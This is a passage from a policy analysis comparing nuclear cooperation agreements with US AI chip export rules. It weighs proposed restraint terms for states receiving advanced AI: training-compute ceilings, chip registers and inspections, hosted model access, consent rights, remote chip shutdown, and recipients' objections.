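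| Who checks | IAEA, nationwide | IAEA, at covered sites | BIS, Emirati authorities and companies | BIS, through security and reporting conditions |
| Remedy after a breach | End cooperation and take goods back | End cooperation and take goods back in some cases | Remove the recipient from the list | Withdraw or refuse licences |
| Review by Congress | 90 days | 90 days | None required | None required |

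Nuclear and AI export rules differ most on military use. Section 123 prohibits military use of nuclear goods, while the July 2026 rule lets the Emirati armed forces receive advanced chips without a licence. Washington regards the UAE as a military partner, and BIS argues that the rule as a whole will help Emirati forces support American interests in the region.

Checks on chip exports are also less independent than checks on nuclear exports. The IAEA, which does not sell nuclear goods, does most of the nuclear checking, while the state supplying chips judges compliance with its own rules, with help from companies that profit from the sales. This can work for tracing missing hardware, but neighbours such as Iran would have little reason to trust it as evidence of Emirati or Saudi restraint.

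Officials have explained why they grant access more fully than why they ask for so little in return. In the July rule, BIS cites the UAE's help against Iran, its role in trade and its more than $1 trillion of investment in the United States. Freifeld (2026) adds in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* that the change creates revenue opportunities for American technology companies. BIS also says the UAE has effective controls on sensitive exports, which is a reason to trust it with American goods. The rule gives no sign that officials considered asking for a limit on training.

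The wider policy suggests why export conditions might not limit training. American officials describe the danger mainly as Chinese access to American computing power, and they present the spread of American AI as a benefit in itself. Gulf governments are buying large clusters partly to develop their own models, so a limit on training would take away some of what they are paying for. American negotiators also have no equivalent of the NPT to cite, and the United States accepts no such limit itself.

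A limit could exist in terms that neither side has published, since BIS does not normally disclose the conditions of individual licences. An unpublished limit would do little for other countries, because neighbours could not rely on it and other governments could not use it as a model to copy or reject, as they could with the UAE's published nuclear promise.

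## Which restraint commitments could be demanded before AI capabilities are shared

Researchers have proposed going further than the American chip rules by asking states to limit their own AI work. Most of these proposals borrow openly from the nuclear system.

### What the proposals offer in return for restraint

O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024), whose title echoes Atoms for Peace, is closest to the bargain behind the NPT. It proposes three commitments. Members would apply common safety standards to the most advanced AI systems, known as frontier AI, on their territory. The states that gain most from AI would share the benefits, especially with poorer members. All members would keep dangerous models, and the chips for making them, from states outside the agreement. The shared benefits would compensate members for the burden of regulation, and a member that broke the rules would risk expulsion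 and the loss of advanced chips and software.

O'Keefe worries that a member could take its share of the benefits and then leave. If that share included chips and model weights, the member would leave with the means to build dangerous systems itself. Shared benefits therefore have to be both valuable to the recipient and "robust to their defection".

Some benefits pass that test more easily than others. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, in which Clare, Manning and Dennis summarise work by the Centre for the Governance of AI and others, distinguishes between sharing the resources for building AI (such as chips, data and training), sharing access to finished systems, and sharing the profits. A state that leaves the agreement keeps the resources, whereas a supplier can cut off access in minutes. Suppliers could make access conditional on common governance rules,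 but the market already provides much of it. Users in more than 150 countries have downloaded open models, whose weights anyone may copy, hundreds of millions of times, and the price of using advanced models is falling fast. That limits how much restraint a supplier can demand in return for access alone.

The proposals also disagree about who should do the checking. In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) propose a new international organisation to certify states rather than companies, modelled on the bodies for civil aviation, shipping and money laundering. It would judge whether a country's own regulator enforces agreed minimum standards. Certified states would refuse imports of goods made with AI from uncertified states, and could also refuse to sell chips to those states. If certification required these trade restrictions, a state that did not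 enforce them would lose its own certificate.

The scheme keeps international inspectors away from companies, which should reassure states that fear for their industrial secrets. Poorer countries could ask the organisation to monitor firms for them. But IAEA inspectors measure uranium themselves, while under this scheme states would have to trust each other's regulators. The scheme also leaves out AI that a state builds for its armed forces or intelligence services.

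In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang put little faith in promises between great powers. They expect rival states to sabotage any AI project that threatens to dominate them, and they think the threat of sabotage gives each side leverage to demand inspections of the other. Their non-proliferation measures are mainly meant to keep AI from terrorists and rogue states. To do this, they want governments to "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium" and record where each one is.

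The most detailed inspection terms come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition that limits training, registers chips and restricts research. Members could keep using AI chips under supervision, and non-members could not buy them. The treaty's aim is much broader than a supplier's usual aims, and Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for it does not exist. But a supplier could write individual terms from it into an ordinary sale, as it could with terms from the nuclear agreements.

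### A ceiling on training

A state could promise never to train a model with more than a set number of computing operations. The closest nuclear equivalent is the 5% limit on uranium enrichment in the US-Saudi agreement. In both cases, the state keeps machines that can exceed the limit and promises not to exceed it.

Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do. Nobody can reliably predict that before training it, so they count operations instead.

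| Operations in a training run | Rule in the draft treaty |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve the run and check its code |
| Above 10^24 | Banned |
| Above 10^23, when continuing to train a model that predates the treaty | Banned |

DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train, so the ban's threshold is below what developers had already reached. As precedent, the draft cites the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which made the great powers scrap warships they had already built.

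Such a promise gives little warning by itself. A data centre with 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second (about the speed of an H100), would pass 10^24 operations in seven hours if it ran at 40% of full speed. It would reach 10^26, the threshold for model weights in the withdrawn diffusion rule, in 29 days.

Inspectors therefore have to know what the chips are doing. Under the draft they could work in the building full time, install tamper-proof cameras and meter the electricity, heat and network traffic. Operators would declare each job, and inspectors could rerun some to check whether the results matched. They could also limit what the hardware can do. Training a large model requires many chips to exchange data constantly, while running a finished model requires much less exchange. Slow cables between groups of chips would let a data centre serve its users but make large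 training runs impractical, at least with the methods of 2025.

Controls built into the chips would be less intrusive, but they are not ready. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop controls that could withstand a capable state secretly trying to cheat, and in November 2025 they knew of no significant progress. A supplier setting terms in 2026 would still need people on site.

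Unlike an enrichment limit, a ceiling on training operations would have to be lowered over time. Uranium at 5% will be as far from weapons grade in ten years as it is today, but the number of operations needed to train a model of a given ability has fallen by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, to keep restricting models that now take 10^26 operations, the ceiling would have to drop to 3.3 × 10^25 after one year and to about 4 × 10^23 after five. Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of seven, or about two years' progress at once.

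Under the draft, the head of the coalition's technical body could lower the thresholds immediately for 30 days, after which the United States and China would have to agree to keep the change. The draft also restricts research into better training methods, which would otherwise keep making the thresholds less effective. A supplier could copy the adjustable thresholds but would struggle to copy the research restrictions, because it would be asking a recipient's scientists to stop work that its own companies were still doing.

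A ceiling on training also does not stop developers from getting better results from a finished model by letting it compute for longer on each problem.

### Declaring chips and finding undeclared ones

A ceiling does little to restrain a state that has uninspected data centres, so a supplier would need AI counterparts to both comprehensive safeguards and the Additional Protocol.

Declaring chips would be easier than declaring uranium. Uranium changes form as it moves through a plant, so inspectors have to weigh and sample it. A chip keeps its form and has a serial number, so inspectors can count chips much as they count fuel assemblies at Barakah. Under MIRI's draft, a state has 120 days to register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. The register lists the chips' type, number, location and, where available, serial numbers. The state must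 update it every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip stays on the register until inspectors certify its destruction, so that nobody can report working chips as scrap.

A supplier can also check the register against its own sales. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes about 90% of the most advanced processors. This check resembles matching export and import reports under the Additional Protocol. It would miss smuggled chips and chips that a country makes itself, as China increasingly does.

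The draft provides for challenge inspections of undeclared places, modelled on those in the Chemical Weapons Convention. The state must open a suspected site within 24 hours of the decision to inspect. In the meantime, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. Each country must accept up to 20 such inspections a year. These terms are tougher in some respects than complementary access, which took seven months to obtain in Iran in 2020. But the United States and China must both approve each inspection, so either could protect its own sites. A supplier dealing with one recipient could decide on inspections itself or leave the decision to an international body.

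Inspectors still need to know where to look. Scher and colleagues think a data centre with 100,000 H100s is hard to hide because of its size and electricity use, and that intelligence services can probably find one with about 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. Informants may be the best way to find small sites. Unlike IAEA safeguards, the draft offers informants asylum and protection from retaliation.

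Inspectors would find less evidence of past activity in a data centre than in an enrichment plant. Centrifuges shed particles that can reveal the enrichment level years later, but a chip keeps no record of past work once its owner has erased the memory. Computing also has no equivalent of material accounting, which checks that the uranium-235 entering an enrichment plant equals the amount leaving in the product and tails. Inspectors can compare a data centre's electricity use with its declared work, but this is a much looser check.

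### The arithmetic of 5,000 hidden chips

Governments want assurance that nobody is secretly training a frontier model, and *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) sets this as the aim of rules on computing power. The number of missing chips that would defeat this aim depends on how long those chips would take to train such a model.

Suppose the state with 100,000 declared chips hides another 5,000 of the same kind, or just under 5% of its total. At 40% of full speed, the hidden chips perform:

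5,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 2 × 10^18 operations a second

A run of 10^26 operations would take 5 × 10^7 seconds, or about 19 months, and one of 5 × 10^26 would take about eight years. Inspectors or an informant could have less time than this to find the site, because faster chips would shorten the runs, as would better algorithms that need fewer operations for the same result.

| Situation | Equivalent of 10^26 operations today | Equivalent of 5 × 10^26 today |
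|---|---|---|
| As above | 19 months | 7.9 years |
| Chips twice as fast | 9.5 months | 4 years |
| Chips three times as fast, or one more year of better algorithms | 6.3 months | 2.6 years |
| Both, or two more years of better algorithms | 2.1 months | 10.6 months |
| Chips three times as fast and two more years of better algorithms | 21 days | 3.5 months |

The state may not need new chips to train faster. An H100 performs about twice as many operations a second in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit, and developers can do much of their training in 8-bit. Scher and colleagues count operations in whichever way gives the higher total, so that a state can't hide half its work by using 8-bit.

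Better algorithms also make it sensible for a cheating state to wait. If it starts after w years, and the work shrinks by a factor of three each year, the whole project takes:

w + 7.9 / 3^w years

The total time is shortest if the state waits about two years before training. The training then takes about 11 months, and the project ends after 2.9 years instead of nearly eight. For the smaller run, waiting saves only about two months. The calculation assumes that progress continues at the same rate and that the state learns of it, which it would if researchers kept publishing. A register that misses 5,000 chips could therefore appear to provide nearly eight years of protection but fail within three.

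The chips would be fairly easy to hide. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and servers and cooling roughly double that, so 5,000 of them need about seven megawatts. That is more than the centrifuge plant in Holdren's example uses, but a factory could account for it. Intelligence services can probably find 10,000 chips, but Scher and colleagues are unsure about 1,000, and 5,000 falls between the two. Splitting the chips up to avoid the 16-chip limit on clusters would take 313 sites, and the slow connections between them would make it very difficult to train one large model.

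Checks at the declared sites must also be accurate enough to detect small diversions. An operator who secretly diverts 5% of the declared chips' time gains as much computing power as the 5,000 hidden chips would provide. Searching the country for undeclared sites would be of little use if inspectors could account for only 90% of the declared chips' activity.

If the state decided to break its promise openly, the hidden chips would hardly matter. All 105,000 chips, declared and hidden, would reach 10^26 operations in 27.6 days, about a day sooner than the declared chips alone. Inspection gives little protection in this case, as with a lawful enrichment plant whose owner leaves the NPT. The supplier has to rely on limiting the number of chips it sells or on being able to switch them off.

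### Using a model without holding its weights

A supplier could let a state use an advanced model while keeping the weights. If the model runs in the supplier's own country, the arrangement resembles the UAE's purchases of foreign fuel. If it runs on servers in the recipient's country under the supplier's control, it is closer to a black-box enrichment plant.

Little needs checking when the supplier hosts the model abroad, because the supplier holds the weights, records the requests and can withdraw the service. This form of sharing also meets O'Keefe's requirement that an arrangement withstand a recipient's defection. It could make other restraints easier to accept. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, advises the US government to help partners obtain useful AI applications, partly to reduce their demand for frontier computing power of their own. Suppliers of reactor fuel have long applied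 the same reasoning to recipients' demand for their own enrichment.

Model weights on a server in the recipient's country are harder to protect than a black-box centrifuge. A thief needs years to build a centrifuge from a stolen design, but can use copied weights as soon as they find chips to run them on. Copying also leaves the original file in place, so an inventory check would not reveal the theft.

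In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang consider it implausible that companies could keep their model weights from the most capable states. They warn that trying could take years and drive away the foreign researchers American companies depend on, so they aim for security against terrorists and insiders. A supplier that hosts its best model in a country with a strong intelligence service should therefore expect that service to be able to get the weights. Even without the weights, a customer can collect a model's answers and train another model on them, although the supplier may notice the unusual volume of requests.

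Because the diffusion rule has been withdrawn, a requirement to keep the recipient from obtaining model weights would have to come from a contract or an agreement between governments.

### Consent before modification or resale

If the supplier hands over weights, it could ask the recipient to get approval before modifying them or passing them on. American nuclear agreements contain similar consent rights over reprocessing and transfers to third countries.

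Modification matters because further training can remove a model's safeguards or strengthen dangerous skills, at a tiny fraction of the cost of training the model from scratch. MIRI's draft would ban such training above 10^23 operations. The 5,000 hidden chips could perform that many operations in 14 hours. Even a cluster of 16 H100s, which the draft leaves unmonitored, could do so in about ten weeks on the draft's assumptions.

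Consent rights over reprocessing work because separating plutonium takes a large, heavily shielded plant and inspectors can count the spent fuel beforehand. Consent rights over modifying an AI model would be harder to enforce, because a government could modify a copy in an ordinary server room and show inspectors the untouched original. The American right to take back nuclear goods has no useful counterpart either, since a state can return or delete one copy of a model and keep another, and nobody can recall weights that have been published.

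A supplier could try to deter leaks by marking each recipient's copy, so that it could trace a stolen model to the recipient it came from. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest a cruder deterrent, in which companies announce that their weights contain hidden backdoors and thieves cannot be sure whether this is true. Such an announcement would also worry honest recipients.

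Consent to the resale of chips is much easier to enforce. Inspectors can count the chips, and suppliers can ask for the location checks that Nvidia's software already makes possible for customers who opt in. A supplier who wants an enforceable consent right should therefore attach it to the hardware and not transfer the weights.

### Limits on use

Every American nuclear agreement with a non-nuclear-weapon state rules out explosive and military use. An AI supplier could similarly forbid recipients from using its systems to design weapons, attack other countries' computer networks or track political opponents.

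The IAEA verifies peaceful use by checking that the material needed for a bomb is still there, so inspectors need not judge a government's intentions. AI has no equivalent material to check, and the same model on the same chips can plan both hospital rotas and military logistics. O'Keefe identifies the chips' many harmless uses as the most obvious flaw in comparing them to highly enriched uranium.

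A supplier that hosts the model can verify customers' identities, filter their requests and withdraw access from those who try to get around the safeguards. Researchers with a legitimate need, such as virologists, could receive fuller access after vetting. But a foreign government using a hosted model would have to let an American company see what its officials ask, and few governments would accept that for sensitive work.

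If the recipient runs the model itself, the supplier has almost no way to check how it is used. Scher and colleagues think it is much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new model than that nobody is using an old one dangerously. In August 2025 they judged that existing models could not obviously do much to speed the creation of superintelligence, which made the problem less urgent, but that judgement becomes less reliable with each new model. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests letting an AI system examine the code and commands at a site and report only whether the operator has complied. This would avoid showing secrets to foreign inspectors, but the paper calls the idea speculative, and both governments would have to trust the inspecting system.

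Narrow limits on visible acts are more promising. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose an international ban on releasing the weights of models with the skills of an expert virologist. Everyone can see a public release, so a breach would be easy to establish. But the damage from a release would be permanent, so the penalty would have to deter it.

Limits on military use look unlikely for now, given the access to chips that Washington has granted the Emirati armed forces.

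### Shutting chips off after a breach

The strongest remedy in the nuclear agreements is the right to stop supplies and take goods back, which is hard to use against a working reactor. A supplier of hosted AI can end the service in minutes. It could have similar power over the chips it sells if they needed its regular permission to keep running.

*Superintelligence Strategy* describes a version of this, which it compares to disabling a stolen phone. A chip would periodically need a new cryptographic signature from the supplier, and would stop working if it did not get one or if it detected tampering. The supplier could also impose milder restrictions, such as letting the chip run finished models but not train new ones, or letting it connect only to approved chips. Under MIRI's draft, the United States and China together could disable chips whose use they could not verify. Until that technology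 works, operators would have to power such chips off and let inspectors confirm that they were off.

If it worked, this would address an open breach better than anything in the nuclear cases, because a government there that expels the supplier's staff still has its plant. The state's run in the example takes 29 days, so if permission lapsed every week, the supplier could stop the run by withholding the next signature.

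There are considerable obstacles to disabling chips remotely. Chips already in use lack the necessary protection, and an owner can refuse the software updates that would add some of it. Nvidia has argued that hackers could exploit any kill switch. A hostile state that found a flaw in the switch could disable a country's hospitals and banks, and a supplier could do the same in a trade dispute. Even with its chips switched off, the recipient state could run models it had already trained, using a smaller number of chips from elsewhere.

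Much depends on who decides whether a breach has occurred. MIRI's draft gives an accused state 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to answer it. If the answer does not settle the matter, the council decides, and it may recommend "protective actions", which could include attacks on the project. In a bilateral sale, the supplier would be both accuser and judge. A chip agreement could copy the UAE's protections against being penalized for accidental violations and against a supplier using its consent rights for commercial advantage. The supplier would give up little by accepting these protections, unless it wanted to use the switch for other purposes.

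### The recipients' objections

Governments that made these commitments would accept foreign inspectors, registers and ceilings, while the supplier would accept none. Brazil has made a similar complaint about the Additional Protocol. The complaint is stronger for AI, because the United States has promised its chip customers nothing comparable to the nuclear-weapon states' commitments on disarmament and inspection.

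Suppliers can answer that nobody has to buy, which is a fair reply from one seller among many but less fair from a country whose companies design most of the world's AI chips. They can also argue that inspection protects the recipient by reassuring its neighbours, but this is true only if the neighbours trust the inspectors.

A better answer would be for suppliers to accept inspection too. Under MIRI's draft, the two leading powers would both declare their chips, and a medium-sized training run in either country would need written approval from both countries' inspectors. Reciprocal inspection could matter more for AI than it has for nuclear weapons, where visits to the weapon states are partly symbolic. The largest and riskiest AI training runs usually take place in the suppliers' own data centres, and recipients have good reason to want to know whether the companies follow their stated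 safety rules.

Suppliers would resist because those data centres hold their most valuable secrets. Trager and colleagues warn that states might try to use a monitoring body to obtain the leading companies' technology, so they would leave contact with companies to domestic regulators. Limited reciprocity could avoid most of the danger. International inspectors could count the supplier's chips, read its electricity meters and confirm that it had carried out promised safety tests, without seeing code or weights. Recipients would gain real information, but they would still be subject to a limit that did not apply to the supplier.

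Permanent dependence is the other main objection. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, point out that countries develop and share AI within existing imbalances of power. Clare and colleagues accept that some kinds of sharing would create a dependence that leading states could exploit, and that those states might see this as an advantage. Recipients have some reason to suspect this, since CNAS recommends that partnerships with the UAE and Saudi Arabia include safeguards to ensure that neither overtakes the American lead in AI computing power. Because that aim is competitive, a Gulf government could reasonably doubt that a ceiling on its training was only about safety.

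Some states may refuse a ceiling even if they are unlikely to reach it. Enrichment makes little economic sense for a small nuclear programme, yet Jordan and Saudi Arabia refused to give up the option. Defenders of a ceiling can argue that most countries will never train a frontier model anyway, since 100,000 H100s cost about $3 billion at 2025 prices, before buildings and power. But the cost of training a model to a given ability is falling by about two thirds a year, so the ceiling may soon constrain many more governments.

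Suppliers could make dependence more tolerable. O'Keefe wants recipient states to take the lead in saying what they need, partly because many poorer countries feel that the IAEA's aid programmes fell short. Several suppliers could jointly guarantee hosted access, as the IAEA's fuel bank does for uranium, so that one government could not cut off a country over an unrelated dispute. A promise could also expire or come up for review after a few years, because the technology changes so quickly. A recipient could ask for terms equal to its neighbours', and for a firmer remedy if it doesn't get them than the consultations the UAE obtained in 2009.

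None of these measures determine how high the ceiling should be. It has to fall each year as algorithms improve to keep dangerous abilities out of reach, but it has to rise with the size of the models that suppliers train for themselves to seem fair to recipients. Suppliers can meet both aims only if they limit their own training as well.
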